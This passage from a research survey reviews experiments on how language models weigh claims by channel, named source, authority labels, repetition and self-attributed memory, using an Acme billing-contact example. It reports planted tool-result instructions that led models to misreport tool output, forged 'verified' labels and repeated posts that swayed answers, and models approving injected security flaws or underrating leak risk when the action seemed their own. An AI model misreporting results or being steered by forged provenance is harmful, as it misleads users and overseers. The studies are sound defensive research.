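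The scenarios behind the two averages contain different rules and attacks, so the 15-point gap doesn't measure the effect of moving the same text from the user's message to a tool result. Wording alone can have an effect of that size. Average compliance rose from 78.3% to 93.2% when the system prompt told the model to reject attempts to override a rule, as well as stating the rule.

McCauley and colleagues also found that models resisted a planted instruction to close other customers' support tickets 94.0% of the time, but resisted an instruction to misreport what the tool had returned only 45.4% of the time. An attacker may therefore find it easier to change what a model reports than to make it take a forbidden action, at least with an average model from this group.

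### Tests with facts

Facts about the user are among the most common things memory software puts in a system prompt. In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) compared putting such a fact in the system message with putting it in the user message. They told six commercial models from 2024 that the user belonged to one of 50 groups, such as Christians, socialists or people with a chronic illness, and then asked the models to describe all 50 groups.

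A second program scored how negative each description was. If sᵢⱼ is the score for group j when the user belongs to group i, the spread for group j is

Bⱼ = maxᵢ sᵢⱼ − minᵢ sᵢⱼ

and the average over all groups measures how much the user's identity changed the descriptions. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, this average was 0.335 higher when the identity was in the system prompt. The difference was 0.197 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 0.127 for GPT-4o and practically zero for GPT-4o-mini. When the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, Claude 3.5 Sonnet described centrists as defenders of an unjust status quo. When the user message did so, it gave a neutral description of people with mixed views.

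Neumann and colleagues also asked the models to rank four cases by priority, such as patients waiting for an organ. In five of the six models, stating the user's identity in the system prompt moved the ranking further from the one the model gave without that information.

The two versions were worded differently, though. The user message was "I am" followed by the identity. The system prompt gave the user's identity and also told the model to answer "in a way that stays true to the nature of this identity". The user message had no such instruction to adapt the answer. The experiment therefore shows that a common style of system prompt can change what a model says about other people, but it can't show that the same bare fact would have more effect in the system prompt than in a user message.

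In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same false content as the result of a tool the model had called, as input from the user, or in the prompt under a heading that presented it as context. For factual questions, they altered web search results to give a plausible wrong answer, such as a former German chancellor in place of the current one. For summaries, another model's report on a document contained a false claim. For arithmetic, a program returned a number that was off by 1% to 100%, sometimes with the wrong sign.

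The table gives the percentage of runs in which the false content ended up in the final answer.

| Content | From a tool | From the user | Under a context heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search results | 75.4 | 77.4 | 82.7 |
| Report on a document | 39.0 | 36.7 | 37.4 |
| Result of a calculation | 40.2 | 1.8 | 3.8 |

For the search results and reports, the channel made little difference, and the tool was not the most persuasive source of false search results. For calculations, the channel seems to have made a very large difference, but Yang and colleagues warn that the conditions also differed in which tools the model had and how the exchange was structured. Most of the models tested could do most of these sums unaided, so one plausible explanation is that a model given a number in the prompt did the sum itself, while a model that had just called a calculator accepted the result without redoing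 the sum.

A model's use of a number also doesn't show that the model trusts it. In the tool condition of the main experiment, two Qwen models that reason before answering mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of the runs where they reported the false number. In most of those runs, their reasoning also included the correct number.

Models don't always defer to a calculation either. *When to Trust Tools?* (2026) audited more than 32,000 cases of models solving mathematics problems with tools. In 40–60% of the cases that went wrong, the model's reasoning contradicted the tool's output, and in over half of the conflicts the model followed its own reasoning. This is broadly consistent with Yang and colleagues' result, since an adoption rate of 40.2% means the models did not report the false number in most runs.

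### Bronder's three studies

*Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (Bronder, 2026), by an independent researcher who builds memory tools, is the most direct attempt to compare the two. It starts from a problem much like the Acme case, except that the unchecked claim is the agent's own conclusion. The memory store returns that conclusion as a tool result with a record number and a timestamp, so it resembles the result of a lookup even though no evidence has been added.

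Bronder's experiments use a simpler, artificial task. Each conversation names an item with an opaque label and asks Claude Opus 5 for the item's colour code. The model must answer AMBER, ORCHID, SABLE or ABSTAIN, and the prompt defines ABSTAIN to mean that the context does not provide a sufficient basis for choosing. The true code never appears as such. One message contains a planted code, usually a wrong one, and Bronder counts how often the model repeats it.

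In the first study, every conversation had five messages:

1. The user names the item and asks the model to retrieve a particular record.
2. The assistant calls a retrieval tool.
3. The tool result contains a record.
4. The assistant makes a statement about an item's code.
5. The user asks the question.

Bronder wrote all of these in advance, so no tool ran. In one version, the tool result gave a code for the target item and the assistant's statement was about a different item. In another, the assistant's statement gave the code for the target item and the tool result was about a different item. A control version had no claim about the target item. In a fourth version, the tool result had ten extra fields, including one that marked the claim as unchecked.

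The table shows how often the model gave the planted wrong code in this and the two later studies.

| Study (August 2026) | No claim | Earlier assistant message | Tool result | Tool result marked unchecked | Announced inline text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First study, 9 August | 0 of 24 | 0 of 22 | 14 of 24 | 15 of 24 | – |
| Replication, 13 August | – | 0 of 24 | 7 of 24 | – | – |
| Same-turn study, 14 August | – | – | 57 of 60 | – | 60 of 60 |

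The assistant's statement had no visible effect. Claude Opus 5 abstained in all 34 scorable trials with that version, including those where the planted code was correct. Two other trials didn't count because the model made an unexpected tool call. When the tool result contained the correct code, the model gave it in 11 of 12 trials, so it was following the record's content. Marking the record as unchecked didn't reduce wrong answers, and correct answers fell to 3 of 12.

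For the replication, Bronder registered the hypothesis and the statistical test in advance. All seven adoptions occurred with the tool result. If the package made no difference, the chance that seven adoptions spread at random over 48 trials would all land in the same pre-chosen half is

C(24, 7) / C(48, 7) = 346,104 / 73,629,072 ≈ 0.0047

so luck is an unlikely explanation for the gap. Its size is much less certain. The rate for tool results halved in four days, for reasons Bronder could not identify, and it also varied with the colour. In the first study, the model adopted SABLE in 8 of 8 trials but AMBER in only 2 of 8.

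On their own, these two studies suggest that a tool result outweighs the model's own earlier statement, which would reverse the order that Wallace and colleagues gave those channels for instructions. But the two versions differed in much more than the channel. The user had asked for a specific record, and the tool result provided it as a database entry. The assistant's statement had no supporting record, and the only record in the conversation was about another item, so abstaining was a sensible reply given the definition of ABSTAIN. Position probably doesn't explain the gap, at least if later text has the advantage, because the assistant's statement came after the tool result.

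The same-turn study tested plain text more fairly. The user's first message now named two records and told the model to inspect both. The last user message contained the tool result, then a second record as ordinary inline text with the same fields, then the question. The tool result named the target item in half of the 120 trials, and the inline text named it in the other half. Bronder had predicted more adoption from the tool result, but the model gave the planted code in all 60 trials where the inline text named the target and in 57 of the 60 where the tool result did. It abstained in the other three.

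The same-turn study shows that plain text can be fully effective when the user announces it as a record and asks the model to read it, so the earlier zeros probably don't reflect a general tendency to give plain text less weight than tool results. The assistant's statement probably failed because of other features of the message, such as its lack of a source or its failure to answer the request for a record. Bronder concludes that the model is sensitive to the whole message package, and that the studies do not show that the tool channel itself has any authority.

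The results also don't show that the channel has no effect. Inline text was already at 60 of 60, so the tool result could not do better. The registered test therefore gave p = 1, which is not evidence that the two packages are equal. Anthropic's format requires a tool result to follow its tool call and to come before any ordinary text in the same message, so the channel, the link to a call and the earlier position always changed together. Bronder also changed the system prompt and the order of messages between the studies, so the jump from 0 to 60 can't be attributed to any one change. An internal review had proposed another version to separate some of these factors, but Bronder did not run it.

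All three studies used one model, one provider's interface and one synthetic task, and none put the claim in the system prompt. The opaque labels and fixed answers may have made the conversations look like a test, in which repeating a record is the most direct way to comply. The model also had no evidence that the planted code was wrong, so repeating it was not necessarily a mistake.

In a separate run before the first study, Bronder gave Claude Opus 5 a tool that returned the correct code. The model called the tool in all 144 conversations. It never adopted the planted code in the 96 trials where that code was wrong, and it answered correctly in the other 48 as well. This run also used different instructions and a different description of when to abstain, so it is only loosely comparable to the first study. Such an easy and always accurate check is rarely available for a claim in a memory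 store.

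## How much does a named source change what a model believes?

A knowledge conflict arises when a retrieved passage contradicts another passage or what the model learned in training. A passage's named source is one of the few clues the model can use to choose between the claims. In experiments that keep a claim fixed and change only its stated source, most models tend to favour claims attributed to institutions and experts. The size of this effect varies greatly, and repeating the competing claim can reverse it.

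### Conflicts with no source named

A model should sometimes follow the context instead of what it learned in training. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives the example of a model that learned that Argentina are the men's football world champions, which stopped being true when Spain won the 2026 final. But if someone has planted a false statement in the prompt, the model should stick to what it learned.

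Fouilhé and colleagues gave 31 open models false statements, such as "the capital of Poland is London", and then asked them about the same facts. Larger models generally gave the answer they had learned in training more often, but phrasing also had a large effect. For Qwen3-14B, replacing the question with an unfinished sentence that began "Of course" changed how often the model gave that answer by 95 percentage points.

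Newer commercial models nearly always follow a single sentence of context that contradicts their training. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) put one false sentence before each of 450 factual questions, such as who directed a certain film. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the models had already answered and were then told that a new source disagreed, the rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%. Instructing models to use their own knowledge cut the rate to between 6% and 71% across five models.

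The single sentence in the first test had no named source, and adding a prestigious one could hardly have made it more effective. A source can matter more when the claim competes with a second passage or with an answer the model already favours.

### Institutions, individuals and repetition

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) invented both the facts and the sources so that nothing learned in training could favour either side. Each prompt showed two tables about a fictional person, company or other entity. The tables differed in one value, such as a date of birth, and the model had to pick one. The sources were government agencies, newspapers, private individuals and social media users. The team ran 7,440 pairs, in both orders, on 13 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters.

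The preference for the source of table A is the change in the probability of A's answer when the prompt names the sources:

SP = P(A | sources named) − P(A | no sources named)

All 13 models preferred a table with a source to one marked "No source available". Overall, they ranked government sources first, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. Eleven models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. The models also favored newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers.

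Most models rarely declined to choose a value, even though the prompts didn't contain enough information to tell which one was true. Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered". With the sources named, only one model gave this option an average probability above 50%, and nine gave it less than 13%.

Repetition overturned the ranking. The team set a government table against a social media claim, which they presented in three ways:

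| How the social media claim appeared | Average shift in preference (points) |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables, each from a different user | 33.9 |
| Two identical tables, both from the same user | 30.0 |
| One table, with two users named above it | 6.2 |

All the models came to prefer the social media claim when its table appeared twice, whether both copies came from one user or each came from a different user. A second copy from the same user adds no evidence, but it had almost as much effect as one from a second user. Two users sharing a single table had little effect. The models apparently responded more to the number of copies than to the number of people behind them. This is a problem for search, which can easily return a post along with several pages that quote it.

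Telling the models to weigh credibility and ignore simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Extra training combined with a prompt about credibility worked better, reducing the effect of repetition by 78–79% in Gemma 3 4B. All the models date from 2025 or earlier and had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. A newer model that reasons might detect that two tables are copies.

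### Real outlets, shops and journals

Models learn the reputations of real sources in training. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, gave 12 models pairs of news stories with the same meaning but attributed to different outlets, and asked which had the higher journalistic standards. They ran similar tests with research papers and products. The larger models had strong and mostly similar preferences.

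The next experiment used real coverage of 3,855 events from AllSides, a site that collects articles from the left, centre and right. The models chose one of three articles about each event. Most favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets, and swapping the outlets' names noticeably changed which articles they chose. They often chose right-leaning articles that carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. Telling the models not to favour any source had little effect on their preference and sometimes strengthened it.

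A label much vaguer than the name of an outlet can also affect which documents a model cites. *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2024) kept the documents the same and changed only whether the prompt described them as written by a human or by a language model. It found that Mistral, Llama 3 and GPT-4 all favoured documents with the human label when citing evidence.

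In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, as agents that search the live web for products, hotels and research papers. In their cleanest experiment, they took two items that met the same requirements, one from a site the model preferred and one from a site it avoided, and swapped the web addresses while keeping the titles and descriptions the same. All 12 models chose an item more often when it had the preferred address, by 19 to 65 points for products, 3 to 24 for hotels and 9 to 21 for papers.

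Source preference may also lead agents to choose worse items. Song and colleagues looked at pairs in which one item met one fewer requirement than the other and the agent selected only one of them. When the worse item came from a preferred site and the better one from an avoided site, the agent chose the worse item 68% of the time (the median across models and domains), compared with only 2% in the reverse case. These figures probably overstate the effect of the name itself, because the team used the same searches to decide which sites a model preferred, and items from those sites may have had merits that the list of requirements missed.

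### Experts and "verified" answers

In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) varied the expertise of a person who endorses an answer. They gave 11 open models of at most 32 billion parameters multiple-choice questions in algebra, law and medicine. Each question appeared once on its own and eight more times with a line saying that a person thinks the answer is, say, B. The eight versions covered four levels of expertise, with the person right in one version and wrong in the other at each level.

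The team measured accuracy and also entropy, which is low when a model puts nearly all its probability on one option:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

The table shows the results for an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on medical exam questions, of which it answered 54.3% correctly without help.

| Who endorses the answer | Accuracy if they are right (points) | Accuracy if they are wrong (points) | Entropy if they are wrong |
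|---|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | −12.7 | −1.9 | +0.131 |
| Third-year medical student | −4.9 | −3.3 | +0.110 |
| Chief medical resident | +11.6 | −9.3 | +0.109 |
| Board-certified physician | +38.1 | −35.6 | −0.261 |

The model's accuracy fell far more when a physician endorsed a wrong answer than when a student did, and only the physician's endorsement made the model more certain than it was with no endorsement. Other models generally did worse as the rank of the mistaken endorser rose, but their certainty changed less consistently. On algebra, for example, Qwen3-4B-Thinking became less certain when a professor endorsed a wrong answer.

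Some of the numbers are odd. Qwen 2.5 14B scored 29.5% on algebra with no endorsement and did 11 points better when a professor endorsed a wrong answer. Mammen and colleagues read the models' probabilities for the options instead of letting them write out an answer, which may explain such low starting scores. The reasoning models therefore apparently had no chance to reason, so their results are weak evidence of how they would behave in normal use.

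Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, had models answer trivia questions in their own words, with a note attributing a specific wrong answer to "the verified source". On questions each model had answered correctly without such a note, GPT-5.4 switched to that wrong answer 44.7% of the time and Grok 4.20 did so 87.5% of the time. Five open models fell in between, while Gemini 3.1 Pro switched only 0.6% of the time.

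GPT-5.4's rate is less than half of GPT-5.5's in Jeripity Venkata's test, where GPT-5.5 accepted a false sentence that had no source. The two tests used different models, questions and prompts, and a statement placed directly before a question may look like the text of a reading exercise. Rates from different experiments therefore can't be compared directly as measures of trust.

In four of the eight models, the same wrong answer had much less effect when it came from a user who claimed to be an expert than when it came from a verified source. The verified source raised GPT-5.4's rate of wrong answers by 34.5 points, while the user lowered it by 3.1. For Grok 4.20, the source raised the rate by 79.6 points and the user raised it by 0.8. The other four models showed a smaller gap or none. But the user was only "pretty sure", so the two versions also differed in how certain they sounded. Kumar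 and Chopra found further signs of a difference in three open models, where removing an internal "source" direction reduced agreement with the source more than agreement with the user.

In an earlier experiment, users influenced models more than a database did. In *LLMs Trust Humans More, That's a Problem!*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) gave six older models two passages with conflicting answers, one from a database and one in the user's message. A wrong passage misled the models up to three times as often when it came from the user. But the user asked the model to read the passage and answer from it, and nothing marked the database as verified. The result resembles that of Bronder's last study, in which Claude Opus 5 almost always adopted a record that the user had told it to inspect.

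Li, Guo and colleagues also asked the models directly which passage was more credible. When told where each passage came from, the models picked the correct one 49–59% of the time, close to chance. When given only the correct passage, they answered 88–94% of the questions correctly, so they could use good evidence even though they could hardly identify it.

### When is deference reasonable?

Following a good source is often sensible. In Mammen and colleagues' medical test, DeepSeek-R1 gained 38.1 points of accuracy when the physician was right and lost 35.6 when the physician was wrong. The advice would improve the model's accuracy overall as long as physicians were right more than about 48% of the time (35.6 / 73.7).

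A simple calculation shows when one source should prevail over another. Suppose that exactly one of two conflicting answers is true. The first comes from a source that is right with probability a, the second from a source that is right with probability b, and their errors are independent. The odds in favour of the first answer are then

a(1 − b) / [b(1 − a)]

These odds are above 1 whenever a is greater than b. The second source can also be the model's own knowledge. GPT-5.4 answered about 92% of Kumar and Chopra's questions correctly by itself, so on an average question it should accept the note only if such notes are right more than 92% of the time. A properly verified answer might well be that reliable, but the model had no evidence that anyone had checked the answer in the note. Anyone can type the word "verified", so a should be the reliability of all text labeled "verified", including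 forgeries.

Models can also keep favoring a named source when its name no longer indicates the better option. Song and colleagues trained three small models to choose between products from invented shops. When one shop's name accompanied the better product in 80% of the training pairs, the models later chose that shop 70–75% of the time even though both products met the request equally well.

A source's reputation is more useful when the evidence is incomplete. Agents sometimes justified choosing a product with no listed price by reasoning that the shop is usually cheap. Adding the same suitable price to both products weakened the preference by 3 to 28 points in all five models tested, but did not eliminate it.

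Models give some weight to whether a source has expertise in the topic. Khan and colleagues found that models chose papers attributed to the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the topic was medicine, but only 19% when it was computer vision. The models handled other credentials less sensibly, often treating an outlet's age in years differently from its founding date. Their preferences can also depend on which form of a source's name they see. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its full name but only 53% under its handle on X. Khan and colleagues warn that attackers could exploit such inconsistencies by imitating trusted brands.

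No fixed ranking of sources would solve the problem. Schuster and colleagues point out that lobbyists can capture institutions, and that people on the margins of society are sometimes more credible than the official account. They also cite a 1951 study in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*.

### Two billing contacts for Acme

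Suppose a search for Acme's billing contact returns two passages. One with the label "company registry" names Dana Reyes, and a forum post names Priya Nair. If a registry counts as a government source and the forum as social media, Schuster and colleagues' ranking predicts that most models will prefer Reyes.

The preference may be slight. Gemma 3 4B favored government sources over social media by only 3.4 points, so starting from even odds, the probability that it answers Reyes would be about 53%. If the search returned the forum post twice, the 33-point shift measured for this model would reduce that to about 20%. Most of the models would also name someone instead of reporting that the passages disagree.

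A careful reader would count the copied post once, check the date of each passage, and ask whether the registry would have the current billing contact. Company registries typically record directors and official addresses, and a firm can change its billing contact without notifying them. A recent post by someone who provably works at Acme could be better evidence.

The label needs checking too. It is good evidence of where the passage came from if software queried the registry and attached it, but anyone could have written the words "company registry" on a web page. If a genuine registry entry is right 90% of the time and a forum post 60%, the odds for Reyes are (0.9 × 0.4) / (0.6 × 0.1) = 6 to 1, or 86%. If there is an even chance that the label is fake, and fake entries are always wrong, the registry passage is right only 45% of the time and the probability for Reyes falls to 35%.

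Even 86% is a poor basis for sending an invoice, because a mistake could give the firm's payment details to a stranger. A careful reader would call Acme on a number already on file. An agent that can't call should show the user both names and where each came from.

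## Does a model trust text more when it is presented as its own?

A passage can seem to be a model's own because the prompt names the model as its author, because it sits in an earlier assistant turn, or because software returns it in a later session as a memory. Each of these has made some models rely more on the passage. The effect ranges from a fraction of a point on a rating scale to the reversal of a risk judgement, and it often disappears when the comparison changes. In the closest existing test of a "memory" against a "document", the smallest models trusted the document more.

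These forms can also occur together, as in Hermes Agent's heading "your personal notes", which combines a memory with a statement of authorship.

### A sentence that names the model as author

Satla and Nagaraj (2026), in *Labels, Sources and Routes*, gave models the same proposed answers and changed only one line, which named the model itself as the author, named another assistant, or left the author out. Across 40 model versions, the average reliability rating on a 1-to-7 scale was 0.105 points higher with the "own" label than with the "other assistant" label, a gap of less than 2% of the scale's range.

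In a separate task, the models saw a wrong answer and then had to give a final answer. All 34 versions with usable data corrected every wrong answer under both labels, in about 2,100 responses. Because every score was perfect, the task could not show a difference between the labels, and it is little evidence about harder questions. The models made more mistakes on 60 public reasoning questions. There, accuracy after a wrong answer was 0.1 to 1.5 points higher with the "own" label than with the "other" label in three groups of models, but these differences could be due to chance. Compared with no label, the "own" label lowered accuracy by 1.4 points in one group of 18 versions.

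Satla and Nagaraj offer two explanations. The label may change the rating a model gives without changing how it picks an answer, or clear evidence may outweigh a preference that would show up on harder problems. If the second explanation is right, the label should affect choices more as the evidence gets weaker.

A label had a larger effect when it came with an argument. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to argue for a wrong option in a multiple-choice question. The same model then answered the question in a new session and, if it was right, read the argument and answered again. The prompt either gave no author for the argument or added a note that the model had produced it "in a separate earlier session when you were asked the same question".

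The table shows how often each model abandoned its correct answer.

| Model | No author given (%) | Attributed to the model (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.3 | 97.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.8 | 80.4 | 4.6 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 64.3 | 83.0 | 18.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 39.3 | 54.3 | 15.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 23.4 | 30.4 | 7.0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 23.0 | 24.0 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 17.5 | 20.3 | 2.9 |
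| Mean | 48.7 | 55.7 | 7.1 |

All seven models changed their answers more often when the note named them as the author. But the note didn't mention that the researchers had ordered the model to defend a wrong option. A model that took the note at face value had some reason to reconsider, since it seemed to have reached a different answer on an earlier attempt. The experiment also compared this label only with no label, so a note naming another model or a document might have raised the rate too. All the models ran with reasoning turned off.

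Who actually wrote the argument seems to have mattered little. When the arguments were longest and no author was given, the models abandoned their answers 50.2% of the time after reading their own argument and 48.6% after reading another model's.

### An earlier turn in the conversation

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, define the bias as a model's tendency to judge an action as more correct or less risky when the conversation implies that the model itself took it. To study it, they had models write patches for real software problems and rate how likely the patches were to be correct. The model gave its rating in the same reply as the patch, in the next turn, or in a new conversation where the patch appeared in the user's message.

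The probability that a randomly chosen working patch was rated above a randomly chosen broken one was 0.99 when the rating was given in a new conversation, 0.92 in the next turn and 0.89 in the same reply. Ratings rose most for broken patches. Another test used patches with security flaws that the model had introduced after reading a prompt injection in the code. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the conversation implied that the patch was its own. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation and at 0 when the leak appeared as its own action.

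Stating who wrote a patch had much less effect. In a new conversation, saying that the model had written the patch, saying that another model had, or not naming an author typically changed the model's average rating by less than half a point out of 10. Placing another model's patch in the assistant's turn also often had little effect. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches as if they were its own, it still distinguished working patches from broken ones with a score of 0.99. In the coding tests, the bias was therefore strongest when the text was in the assistant's turn and the model had really written it.

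Results on other tasks were mixed. In 200 computer-use scenarios that the models had not generated, such as phishing emails, ratings still shifted towards lower risk. But of ten models that judged the harmfulness of open-ended texts they had not written, seven were harsher on average when the text appeared as their own. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason did not consistently reduce the bias. The tests were short, so it is unclear what happens to the bias over the many turns of a real agent's work.

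A visible earlier answer can also make a model less likely to change its answer. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two possible latitudes for a city, then showed it advice from a fictitious model with a stated accuracy. Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when its original answer was visible and 32.5% of the time when the researchers replaced that answer with "xx". When the advice contradicted the original answer, the rates were 39.2% and 85.0%.

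Some of the changes with a hidden answer were random, because the researchers used a setting that makes replies vary. But Gemma's confidence also rose by 0.21, on a scale from 0 to 1, when it could see its answer, although the answer contained no new information about the city. The effect disappeared when the researchers told Gemma that the visible answer came from a different language model. Gemma then changed the answer 33.2% of the time when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. This suggests that a label can cancel the effect of an earlier answer, even though Khullar and colleagues found that a label alone has little effect.

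Models can still reject a clear mistake that seems to be their own. When researchers gave Gemma the simple task of picking the even number out of two and replaced its answer with the wrong one, Gemma changed it 74.5% of the time.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, found a much larger problem in models that had to continue from an error. Tsui put the same mistake, such as "The answer is 3" for 1 + 1, either at the end of the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. The blind spot is

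1 − (accuracy when the error is in the model's reply) / (accuracy when the error is in the user's message)

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in its accuracy when an error appears in its own reply instead of the user's message. A model that reaches the right answer 90.6% of the time after a user's error but only 46.2% after its own has a blind spot of 1 − 0.462/0.906 = 0.49. The average over 14 open models without reasoning was 0.645. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%, so the models could often correct the mistake but did not start doing so unprompted. Reasoning models had a small blind spot or a negative one, and a negative one means that they corrected errors in their own replies slightly more often than errors in the user's message.

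The comparison changes more than the apparent author, because the model continues an unfinished reply when the text is presented as its own but starts a new reply when the text is in the user's message. Planted errors may also exaggerate the problem. When Tsui put mistakes that models had actually made and left uncorrected in the user's message, the models caught only 4.3–10.8% of them.

Training data may explain much of the blind spot. Tsui counted words such as "wait", "but" and "however" in eight training datasets. In five datasets for ordinary chat models, the median example contained none of these words, while in two large collections of reasoning traces it contained 30 and 170. A model trained on few examples of an assistant contradicting itself mid-reply may be less likely to do so. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 reasoning traces reduced its blind spot by 76%.

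Models do not always trust text more when it appears in an earlier assistant turn. In Bronder's studies, Claude Opus 5 never repeated a false code that appeared only in an earlier assistant message. When earlier replies do have an effect, the harm can build up over a conversation. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found that deleting a model's earlier replies could restore some of the accuracy it had lost in multi-turn mathematics, perhaps because premature answers had interfered with later ones. In *A Push Down the Mountain* (2026), an agent playing a Deutsche Bank trading desk reads its own past messages to UBS before each decision. When the prompt stressed losses or blame, that record filled with the agent's own agreements.

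### Why labels and turns give different results

A label saying that the model wrote a text is a claim in someone else's message. The model can discount that claim, and the text may not resemble anything the model would write. A real earlier turn has the assistant's role tags around it and contains words to which the model itself assigned high probability. It is also part of the conversation the model is continuing, and training favours conversations in which the assistant stays consistent.

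The task also matters. When a model rates text out of 7, neither 5 nor 6 is exactly right, so a slight preference can affect the rating. When a question has a clear answer, evidence for that answer can override the same preference. Tsui's models had to interrupt their own reply rather than rate text or reconsider a finished answer. Interrupting is probably harder for a model that hasn't been trained to do it.

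The experiments also use different comparisons to test ownership. Satla and Nagaraj compare the model with another assistant, Nikeghbal and colleagues compare it with an unnamed author, and Khullar and colleagues compare an ongoing conversation with a new one. The text presented as the model's own can also support either side of a disagreement. The "own" label made models in *Who Flips?* more likely to change their answers, while a visible earlier answer made Gemma less likely to. Both results are consistent with a pull towards text that seems to be the model's own, so the rate at which a model changes its answers is a poor measure of that pull unless the experimenter says which side the text supports.

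### A memory of an earlier judgement

*Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) compared the effects of presenting the same opinion as a memory, an instruction or a suggestion. For each moral dilemma, the researchers found the position a model usually took on a seven-point scale and picked one of the other six as the opinion to present. They also varied whether they attributed it to the model itself, the user or another AI.

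Three older models adopted the opinion much more often when it was presented as their own past judgement than when it was presented as a third party's suggestion. The rates were 90% and 29% for GPT-4o, 80% and 36% for DeepSeek-V3.2, and 100% and 47% for Qwen 2.5. Newer models adopted the opinion much less often when it was presented as their own, from 12% of the time for GPT-5.4 to 42% for Qwen 3.7 Max.

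This is the best evidence that a model can trust text more when it is presented as a memory, but it concerns judgements on questions without an agreed answer. Sticking to a past judgement is a reasonable way to settle such a question, and a suggestion is easy to reject because calling it a suggestion implies that the model may decline it. The Acme line, which names Dana Reyes as the billing contact, records something the agent read in an email rather than a judgement it made, so the memory can be no more reliable than that email.

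A past judgement can also be evidence if the earlier session had information that the current one lacks. For example, an agent might have concluded in March that an invoice was a duplicate after comparing two files that it can no longer open, so some deference to that conclusion makes sense. Deference wasn't justified in Kumaran and colleagues' test, because Gemma was given the same question both times.

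Without a label, models may not be able to tell which information they produced themselves. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models with pairs of words. The prompt supplied the first word of each pair, and either the prompt or the model supplied the second. The model later had to say where the second word had come from. When the test demanded little memory, the models identified their own words almost perfectly. After a delay, they lost their advantage on these words and did slightly better on words the prompt had supplied. If the same happens over longer periods, a model given text headed "your personal notes" has little basis for checking whether the heading is true.

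### Old notes and current information

*The Memory Trust Gap* (Hu and Ramachandran, 2026) is the most detailed study of how models use stored notes. The researchers tested four Qwen3 models, with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, on 300 scenarios in which a stored fact might be out of date. In each scenario the model chose one of three actions, and the researchers rotated the order of the options so that a preference for one position could not affect the results.

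They used two measures. Reliance is the probability that the model acts on the outdated value, and the effect of the memory is the change in accuracy compared with having no memory:

reliance = P(action = outdated value)

Δ_mem = accuracy with the memory − accuracy without it

In half the scenarios, the model needed the stored fact. For example, it might have to book the user's usual airline when the note names one the user no longer favours. The smallest model relied on the note 92% of the time, and the others did so 99–100% of the time. Hu and Ramachandran call this over-trust, but the models had no other information, so following the note was sensible. When the memory contained both the old and the current value, the two smaller models chose the old one half the time and the two larger ones almost never did.

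The other scenarios tested trust more directly, because the prompt also contained the current value from an authoritative source. For example, a calendar might list a meeting in Room B while an old note lists Room A. Without a note, all four models answered correctly at least 98% of the time. The researchers then made the note look more plausible in three steps, for instance by making it seem more recent. The table shows how often the models followed the note.

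| Model | Plain old note (%) | Step 1 (%) | Step 2 (%) | Step 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 19 | 48 | 43 | 63 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 43 | 45 | 72 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0 | 9 | 83 | 93 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0 | 2 | 94 | 100 |

The largest model was therefore the most resistant to slight changes and the most vulnerable to strong ones. At step 3, the note reduced its accuracy from 100% to 0%.

To find out which cues were responsible, Hu and Ramachandran varied four features of the note independently, giving 2⁴ = 16 versions of each scenario. A feature's effect, in percentage points, is average reliance in the eight versions with it minus average reliance in the eight without it.

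| Change to the old note | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the "[NOTES]" label | +23 | +39 | +30 | +32 |
| Date it later than the current value | +26 | +15 | +52 | +56 |
| Give it an official-sounding source | +13 | +11 | +12 | +14 |
| Put it first instead of last | +22 | −1 | −14 | −11 |

Labeling the text as a note lowered all four models' reliance on it by 23–39 points. If models gave extra trust to their own notes, the label should have raised reliance.

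A later date had the largest effect on the two bigger models. A single day was enough, and a longer gap added little. Those models also read the dates correctly, so misunderstanding them was not the cause. It is debatable whether relying on the note was a mistake. If a note from Tuesday says Room A and a calendar entry from Monday says Room B, the meeting may well have moved. The experiment counts Room A as wrong because, by design, the calendar is always right. Marking the correct item "[AUTHORITATIVE]" reduced reliance on the note by 42 points in the 4B model and 33 in the 8B model, but by at most 6 in the smaller two. A written rule to prefer the newest authoritative source had little effect and sometimes made things worse.

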